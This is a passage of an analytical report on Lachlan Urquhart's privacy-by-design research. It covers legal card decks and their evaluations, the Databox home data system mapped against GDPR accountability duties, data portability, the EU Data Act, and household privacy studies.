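The designers' comments on their own abilities are more convincing because they were less flattering to the project. They felt ill-equipped to act as regulators, and some thought involving designers in data protection was "lovely in theory" but unrealistic. Group 3 would rather have worked with an outside lawyer. Groups 3 and 4 asked the facilitator for more detail about breach notification, and participants said the cards needed more legal content before a team could design with them. They also pointed out that detecting a breach is harder and more expensive than announcing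 one, a point missing from the card.

### Bigger decks

Urquhart's next deck covered the whole GDPR. He wrote the cards' text after the EU institutions agreed on a final version of the regulation, and admitted in Horizon's *New Information Privacy (by Design) Cards* (2016) that cutting long legal paragraphs down to card size was "no easy task". Four of the deck's five legal suits were meant to be acted on, and covered designers' responsibilities, users' rights, data protection principles and consent, and international issues such as transfers to the US. The fifth gave background definitions of terms such as personal data and controller.

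Urquhart ran workshops with interface designers, programmers and business strategists, using a hypothetical system such as a driverless car. In his Horizon interview, he recalled that a follow-up focus group turned into a legal clinic, with participants asking about their own companies' problems. Small firms had no one else to ask, and they thought the cards would help them learn which questions to raise. The episode shows demand for help, though the participants may have valued having a lawyer present more than the cards. According to a later University of Nottingham page, master's students in IT law at Strathclyde were also due to use the cards in 2017.

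Printed cards go out of date when the law changes. In 2015, the draft GDPR's 24-hour deadline for reporting breaches alarmed Group 4, but the final version generally allows 72 hours to notify the authority, and requires a company to tell the people affected only when the risk to them is high. The draft also made explicit consent the general standard, while the final text requires it only in certain cases, such as for health data.

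Urquhart then made two more decks, Moral-IT and Legal-IT, with Peter Craigon, a researcher at Nottingham. Horizon's *Towards Moral-IT and Legal-IT by Design* (2018) announced workshops with both. According to Horizon's *Moral IT and Legal IT Decks*, the Legal-IT deck translates five European frameworks on data protection and cybersecurity, including the GDPR, the 2001 Cybercrime Convention and a draft e-Privacy Regulation that never became law. Legal-IT is the closest successor to the 2016 deck, but Urquhart and Craigon do not appear to have published an evaluation of it.

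Urquhart and Craigon (2021) evaluated the Moral-IT deck, which has 52 cards in suits for privacy, law, ethics and security. Each card asks an open question about "your technology". In *The Moral-IT Deck*, they combined the cards with a board that takes a team through a short impact assessment. The team names its technology and the main ethical risk, picks about five cards for related risks and ranks them. It then adds safeguards and notes possible obstacles to implementing them. This process addresses a weakness of the 2015 exercise, which ended with a discussion and no plan.

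Twenty people tried it in five workshops that lasted two and a half hours on average. Sixteen were academics in four groups, each working on its own research project, and four came from industry. One academic group was building a camera system that detects emotions without storing pictures, and wanted to show users how the system handled their data. The group considered a display in which data filled up and drained away like a liquid, but wondered whether this would be a "parlour trick" that misled people about what the system did. They didn't settle the question, but they were now discussing transparency as a specific design problem.

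Urquhart and Craigon also conclude that the cards "level the playing field", so that junior or less expert members can take part. Their main example is an exchange in which one participant persuades the others that bias matters more than autonomy. This exchange took place in the industry group, where most participants had never met, so there was little hierarchy for the cards to reduce. The researchers gave out questionnaires before and after the workshops but do not report the answers, which might have shown whether anyone's views changed.

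The industry group feared that if they paid for ethical safeguards, a less scrupulous competitor would undercut them. Cards cannot solve this problem, but legal duties can help if someone enforces them, because they bind the competitor too.

Since these workshops, *ELSI NOTE 37*, from Osaka University, has presented a Japanese version of the Moral-IT deck with simpler wording, and Craigon has combined the cards with design fiction to examine data sharing in the food system.

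### Student teams with real clients

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the people who made the cards, which is common in the field. *Evaluating the Use of Persuasive Design Cards for Novice Designers* quotes a 2019 review by Roy and Warren, who found that developers usually test their own decks and called for more independent trials.

Tang, Brockman and Patil (2021), in *Promoting Privacy Considerations in Real-World Projects in Capstone Courses with Ideation Cards*, came closer to one. None of them had worked on the 2015 paper, but they were not complete outsiders. Part of their funding came from a US National Science Foundation grant that Horizon's *Privacy by Design Cards* (2016) describes as supporting a "US partner project", and Urquhart (2016), in *BILETA 2016*, lists Patil among the project's researchers. They also made their own deck of 29 cards, based on American and international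 privacy principles instead of the GDPR.

The participants were 106 undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, in 24 teams. Each team was building software for an outside sponsor, such as a company or a non-profit, so it did not need the system card. A team drew a user card, a constraint card and two regulation cards, spent about five minutes on each, and then discussed all four together for ten minutes.

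Many students did not know what counted as personal data. A team building a camera to monitor parking spaces said it collected none, because it cared only about the cars. Then one member pointed out that the camera would record licence plates and faces. In another team, one student thought a name could be personal data, while another limited the term to things like bank details. The American cards used the term without defining it, whereas Urquhart's 2016 deck had a background card that explained it. The students' confusion suggests that such definitions are worth including, even though they are dull.

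The students also had trouble with responsibility. One team, whose sales tool used social media data, assumed that people had already consented when they joined Facebook or Instagram. Teams that got their data from someone else rarely planned protections of their own. This would be a serious mistake under the GDPR, because a company that reuses data as a controller needs its own legal ground for doing so.

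Students also did more when they controlled more of the system. One team's document system would plug into the sponsor's other products, but the team knew nothing about the sponsor's security and left it to the company. Teams with standalone products made firmer plans. One, working on a patient login, decided to lock every function until the patient had signed a waiver. Tang and colleagues rightly present this as developers taking an active role, but the design has the same flaw as the car that treats turning on the ignition as consent, because the patient must agree or go without the app.

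The researchers coded 636 segments of discussion about the regulation cards on a five-level scale of how deeply the students were thinking. The lowest level, working out what an idea means, accounted for 41.4% of segments, and the highest, drawing general lessons, for 5%. Students suggested a change without a concrete plan 91 times, but adopted one with a plan only 11 times. The consent card produced the longest discussions, averaging 41 lines of transcript, while the data minimisation and accountability cards averaged fewer than 20. Students had clicked through many consent forms, whereas data minimisation is invisible to users, though it is much closer than consent to the core of Article 25.

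A concrete plan could also leave a card's question unanswered. The question on the Notice card is how a system will tell users about the data it collects. A team building a scheduling system for healthcare providers responded with a detailed plan to encrypt its database. The researchers count this response among the rare successes, but encryption, though sensible, doesn't tell users about the data collected.

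The first eight teams met two weeks before they had to stop changing their code, and most of the students said it was too late to use any of the ideas. The researchers moved the sessions for the other 16 teams to the first term, when work was just beginning, and those students found the timing useful. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the five-minute limit may partly explain the low level of reflection. Each team also had only one session.

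### Why the studies cannot show better compliance

These researchers all recorded what people said and planned in a meeting, and none examined a finished product. The car and the bracelet used in 2015 were imaginary, and the Moral-IT workshops ended with a completed board. The American students built software, and 21 of the 24 teams reported afterwards on the changes they intended to make. However, their sponsors' confidentiality rules prevented the researchers from checking whether the teams made those changes.

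The studies also had no comparison groups. Three of the four groups in 2015 were already discussing users' data before they saw a regulation card, so some of the good ideas would probably have come up anyway. A checklist or an hour with a lawyer might have worked as well as the cards.

A proper test would give the cards to some teams and ordinary written guidance to others, then ask lawyers to assess the finished products without knowing which team had used what. It would be expensive, and the lawyers might disagree about which measures were "appropriate". Better records of how teams use the cards would help. In *Card Mapper*, Darzentas, Velt and colleagues (2019), including Urquhart and Craigon, logged which cards fed into 113 student designs for mixed reality games. A similar log for a legal deck could link a card to a feature that an assessor can check, such as how long a thermostat keeps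 its readings or whether data sharing is off by default.

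## The Databox: building legal accountability into a home device

The designers in the 2015 card workshops wanted to keep data on the device. Urquhart later joined a team building a small home computer for this purpose, the Databox, which stores a household's data and lets outside firms' apps process it there. In *Demonstrably doing accountability in the Internet of Things* (2018), Urquhart, Lodge and Crabtree listed what the GDPR requires of a controller and compared the Databox with that list.

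They start from the accountability principle in Article 5(2), which requires the controller to follow the data protection principles and be able to demonstrate that it does. A thermostat manufacturer that deletes old motion readings on schedule has complied with the limit on storage. To be accountable, it also needs evidence to show a regulator or a customer, such as a record of the deletions. International guidelines had made controllers accountable since 1980, but the GDPR introduced the explicit duty to demonstrate compliance.

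The GDPR does not define what counts as a demonstration. Urquhart and his co-authors borrow an answer from the privacy scholar Charles Raab, who compares giving an account to telling a story. In the simplest version, an organisation reports what it did. A stronger version lets other people question the story and tell their own, and the strongest adds penalties for a poor account. Most privacy notices offer only the simplest version.

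Article 5(2) mentions only the principles in Article 5, but Article 24 requires controllers to be able to show that they follow the whole regulation. Urquhart and colleagues therefore treat accountability as covering all of it, and condense the resulting obligations into seven requirements for developers.

| Requirement | What the controller must do | Main GDPR articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limit initial collection | Collect only what a stated purpose needs, and keep it no longer than necessary | 5(1)(b), (c), (e) |
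| 2. Restrict international transfers | Send data outside Europe only with adequate protection | 44–47 |
| 3. Respond to control rights | Let people see, correct, restrict, move or erase their data, or object to its use | 15–21 |
| 4. Guarantee transparency | Explain the processing clearly, including automated decisions, and keep records | 12–14, 22, 30 |
| 5. Ensure lawfulness | Have a legal ground, such as valid consent | 4(11), 5(1)(a), 6–9 |
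| 6. Protect storage and security | Keep data accurate and secure, and report breaches | 5(1)(d), (f), 32–34 |
| 7. Articulate and respond to responsibilities | Assess risks, use certificates and codes, appoint a data protection officer where required, and design for data protection | 25, 35, 37, 39–43 |

They call the list a starting point and do not claim it is exhaustive. Data protection by design appears only in the last row, although the Databox is an attempt to apply it to all seven rows.

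### Whose invention it was

*Building Accountability into the Internet of Things*, by Crabtree, Lodge and colleagues, describes the Databox. The paper has 16 authors, including Urquhart and McAuley, from Nottingham, Cambridge, Imperial College London and Queen Mary University of London. The design goes back to the Dataware model, which McAuley published with Richard Mortier and James Goulding in 2011. In that model, a company sends its question to the place where a person's data are kept and gets back only the answer.

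Urquhart's distinctive contribution is the legal analysis, both the seven requirements and the argument about how far the Databox meets them. He did not co-write the 2011 paper or the 2015 and 2016 papers that developed the Databox itself.

### From a sensor to an outside company

In a home with a Databox, an electricity monitor sends its readings to a data store on the Databox itself. Each source has its own encrypted store, which runs in a container, sealed off from other software. Someone who broke into the electricity store would have to break into another to read the door sensor's data. Urquhart and colleagues compare this design to a honeycomb, in contrast to the "honey pot" of a central server.

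Companies that want to use the data write apps, which the householder downloads from an app store. Each app runs in its own container in the home. It can read from the data stores it has permission to use, perform a calculation, and then switch on a device, save the result or send it to the company, while the raw readings stay on the box.

Before installing an app, the user has to complete its manifest, which is both a notice and a settings form. The notice has three layers. The short one gives the app's purpose and risk rating, the condensed one gives the information Article 13 requires, such as who will receive the data, and the last contains the full legal terms. In the settings, the user chooses how often the app may collect and report data and, where the app allows a choice, which sources it may read. For example, a user could allow hourly electricity readings but refuse access to location.

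The Databox converts these choices into rules that software can apply. A component called the arbiter checks the rules and issues tokens that give apps access to particular data stores. An app without the right token cannot read the data. If an app is limited to collecting readings once an hour, the Databox enforces that limit, whereas users of an ordinary website have to rely on the company to keep its promise.

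Each store also keeps an audit log of every query, every command to a device and every transfer of data out of the Databox. The user can use a dashboard to inspect this log, preview a result before it leaves and stop an app at any time.

The last component is for developers, who build apps in a software toolkit by connecting blocks for data sources, calculations and outputs. Each block has a range of possible risk ratings between 0 and 5, and its settings determine the rating within that range. Sending data to further recipients outside the EU raises the rating, as does controlling doors or heating. The developer sees the rating while building the app, and customers see it in the app store. Apps that send no data out of the home also get a badge there.

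Developers learn about the law at a more useful time this way than in a card workshop, because they can see the effect of a choice as they make it. But somebody has to decide how risky each block is, and Crabtree and colleagues accept that the ratings are "by no means infallible". They also note that ordinary components can become risky when combined.

### How the insurance app works

The preprint of *Demonstrably Doing Accountability in the Internet of Things* (Urquhart, Lodge and Crabtree, 2018) illustrates the system with an app that helps an insurer price home insurance. The app starts with a list of times and power readings in watts. The readings might jump at half past seven, when someone boils a kettle, and then stay low from nine until five.

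The app's first function turns the readings into a table showing the probability that the house is occupied at each time of day. For example, it might be 0.9 at breakfast and 0.1 at noon. A final function combines the table with location, alarm and door sensor data to produce a single score, which goes to the insurer for use in a quote.

Apps built with the toolkit come with an inspection screen, so the householder can follow the data through each of these steps. She might find that the app has marked the house as empty every afternoon because her father, who naps then, uses hardly any electricity. She could not have learned this from a privacy notice, and it gives her a specific reason to challenge the score or, in Raab's terms, to question the company's story.

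The insurer never receives the power readings, which is a real gain in data minimisation. It does receive the score, though, and the score determines what she pays. Inspection shows her how the app reached it but not whether the insurer uses it fairly, since the insurer sets the price on its own computers. (The published version of the paper replaces this example with health insurance, where the app predicts life expectancy and the risk of critical illness from shopping and fitness data. There the result that leaves the home may be more sensitive than most of the readings behind it.)

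Crabtree and colleagues also warn that a developer with several apps in the same home could combine outputs that are harmless on their own into a detailed profile. They suggest another app that would monitor for this and alert the user.

### Where the legal mapping weakens

Urquhart and colleagues conclude that the requirements for international transfers and control rights are "negated" if an app sends nothing out of the home. This is convincing for an app that only runs the heating. But an insurer needs a result from its app, and the Databox can't control what happens to that result once it leaves the home. The mapping is therefore weakest for apps whose makers want to know something about the household.

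The paper also acknowledges that the Databox supports only consent as a legal ground for processing, although the GDPR provides six. Users can easily withdraw consent by stopping the app, which ends the processing. But relying on consent also raises the problems that Urquhart's interviewees described. A householder who can get affordable insurance only by accepting the app may not be consenting freely, and her completing a manifest does not show that her father agreed to a record of his afternoons.

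Devices that send data to the cloud first are a bigger problem. The Databox can fetch a copy if the manufacturer provides a way, but the manufacturer still has the original and processes it on its own terms. The owner of such a thermostat gains a useful local copy, but the company collects as much data as before. Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge that the full benefit depends on manufacturers allowing local control of their products.

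In the preprint, but not in the published article, Urquhart and colleagues also admit that Article 12's requirement to give information in plain language "cannot be enforced technologically". The manifest has a space for a plain description, but the app's developer has to write it. Software can check that the space contains text, and perhaps that the sentences are short, but it can't check whether the householder's father would understand them.

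Demonstrating compliance also poses a practical problem, because the insurer has the duty to do it but the audit log is on a machine in its customer's home. According to the paper, the log should help regulators with their inquiries, but the paper does not explain how the insurer would get access to the log or what would happen if the customer had deleted it.

### Moving the app instead of the data

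Article 20 of the GDPR gives people the right to data portability, which lets them obtain their data in a machine-readable form and take them elsewhere. In *Realising the Right to Data Portability for the Domestic Internet of Things*, Urquhart, Sailaja and McAuley (2018) see this right as a reason to reconsider how the IoT handles data in general. They ask why companies should collect everything centrally if they will have to find, package and hand over each customer's readings on request.

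The right applies only where the processing is automated and rests on consent or a contract, and only to data that the person provided. The Article 29 Working Party interpreted "provided" to include data that a device observes, but not what a company infers from them. Urquhart and colleagues use the Nest learning thermostat as an example. A customer could probably obtain the record of movements that it detected, but not the heating schedule that its algorithm worked out. She would most want to take the schedule to a rival product, because without it the new thermostat would have to learn her habits again.

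The same exclusion applies to the insurance score. She could still ask the insurer for a copy under the right of access in Article 15, which is not limited to data she provided. But she would have no right to receive it in a form that another insurer's software could use.

Their solution is the personal information management system, a store that the user controls and that companies must ask to use. They discuss five such systems, including the Databox and Mydex, an online personal data store. To switch to a competitor, a Databox user installs the competitor's app and lets it read the same stores, so the data do not have to move. An app can also save its results in a new store on the box. The next app could in principle read a heating schedule saved there, although the two developers would still need compatible formats.

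The paper acknowledges several obstacles. Most people won't work with raw data files, and many skip extra steps that protect their privacy because they care more about getting to the service. Some would trust a familiar company more than a single box that holds all their data. Portability can also cause conflict within a family. Parents may want a record of when their teenagers come and go, while the teenagers may want to move that record out of their parents' reach.

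### What the Data Act now requires

The EU's Data Act gives users of connected products a separate right to the data they generate. DIHK's *Data Act*, guidance from the German chambers of commerce, lists smart home appliances among the devices the law covers. According to LexBlog's *The EU Data Act's Access by Design Deadline* (2026), the law also covers related services, which are digital services linked to a product that affect how it works. A thermostat's phone app would be one example.

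Heuking's *Data Act* (2026), a law firm note, explains that most of the Act has applied since 12 September 2025 and that the design duty in Article 3(1) followed on 12 September 2026. This duty requires companies to build products so that users can access the data directly. *Data access*, from the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur, adds that the duty applies to products and related services placed on the market after that date, and only where direct access is relevant and technically feasible. Otherwise the user has to ask the company that holds the data.

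The Data Act's access duty resembles what Urquhart, Sailaja and McAuley wanted, because it makes access a feature of the product that no longer depends on a later request. But direct access can mean a cable, a Bluetooth connection or an interface to the manufacturer's server. A thermostat that uploads every movement it detects can therefore satisfy the duty if its owner can download the readings. The Databox was meant to reduce what the manufacturer receives, which the duty does not require.

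The Act could still help a device like the Databox. One of the Databox's main weaknesses was that it depended on manufacturers to make data available, and new products now have to do so in many cases.

The European Commission has proposed amendments in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Data Act September 2026 Deadline* (2026) reported in June that the proposal would give companies more room to refuse access in order to protect trade secrets, but would leave the core access rules unchanged. It was then unclear whether or when the EU would adopt the proposal.

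### What households thought

The Databox is designed around a user who decides what outside companies may know, but most homes contain several people, and much of the data concerns all of them. *The cardboard box study* (Kilic, Crabtree and colleagues, 2021) investigated how people who live together think about this. Urquhart was not an author, but the study tests an assumption behind the device he had analysed.

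The Databox was not ready for use in homes when the study took place in late 2018, so the researchers visited 22 UK households with two cardboard boxes. The 38 participants sorted 24 cards, each describing a kind of data, into a red box for data they would keep private and a blue one for data that people they knew could see. The researchers were more interested in people's reasons than in where they put the cards.

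For 18 of the 24 kinds of data, including browsing history, photos and household appliance data, more participants would allow access than refuse it. They firmly wanted to keep only four kinds private: messages, financial data, biometric data and data from a smart bathroom. Many felt they had little to hide, and their households already knew much of the information. One couple, who had access to each other's personal devices as well as the family iPad, said of their own devices, "It is not intentionally shared; it just is shared."

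Privacy mattered on particular occasions, usually when someone might have to explain what their data showed. One couple recalled an argument that began when a documentary about prostitution appeared in their viewing history. Others did not mind a partner knowing that they had spent £100, but did not want the partner to know that they had spent it on sweets. A child under ten refused to let her parents hear what she said to Siri. Kilic and colleagues conclude that privacy within the home mainly protects relationships, and that people decide case by case who should see what.

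This complicates the idea of accountability behind the Databox. A family can use a log to question an insurer, but one family member may also use it to question another. For example, the insurance app's occupancy table could reveal that a teenager who was supposed to be at home revising had gone out.

The Databox dashboard provides for households with separate accounts and sharing permissions, and it can require everyone who shares a data source to agree before anyone deletes it. But Kilic and colleagues doubt that families will set privacy rules in advance, or that such rules would fit the situations that arise. They are criticising other systems for managing shared data, but the criticism also applies to the dashboard's permissions. A more human-centred design would make it easy to decide at the moment of sharing, and to share less detail. For instance, a family might see its total heating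 use for the week without a record of who was in which room.

The findings call for some caution because the researchers recruited through their own social networks, and members of a household answered in front of one another, which makes it hard to learn what teenagers hide from their parents. Some participants also misread cards as asking about companies. Three quarters of participants could see a place for a Databox in their lives, but they were responding to a description and a cardboard model. Most of those who rejected it worried about the risk of keeping all their data in one place, much as predicted in the portability paper.

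### Evidence to Parliament, and the Databox since

In June 2022, Urquhart, McAuley, Crabtree and two colleagues submitted evidence to the UK House of Commons committee on digital, culture, media and sport for its inquiry into connected technology. In *Response to Call for Evidence* (McAuley, Crabtree and colleagues, 2022), they presented the Databox as proof that a home can have personalised services while sharing very little data. They also argued for local processing on the practical ground that a household's broadband connection is a single point of failure. A smoke alarm that relies on the cloud to sound, for example, can't do so when the connection is down.

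They also defended the project's legal basis, warning that attempts to change UK data protection law could remove the accountability principle and the duty to carry out impact assessments, and so weaken the tools that keep connected devices safe. They asked for better enforcement of data protection by design and a clearer division of duties between companies and householders, who may themselves count as data controllers.

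The submission described Matter, a new industry standard for smart homes, as an effort similar to the Databox. Matter gives different companies' devices a common way to communicate and lets people control them over the home network instead of through the cloud, which partly addresses the problem of devices that depend on a manufacturer's servers. But as the submission describes it, Matter has no equivalent of the manifest, the arbiter or the audit log, the parts of the Databox that Urquhart had mapped onto the GDPR.

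The Databox remained a research system. Before the GDPR took effect, Crabtree and colleagues called it "largely symbolic", though they had a working early version and had published the source code. The 2022 evidence still recommended it as a model, but mentioned no commercial release or households using one.
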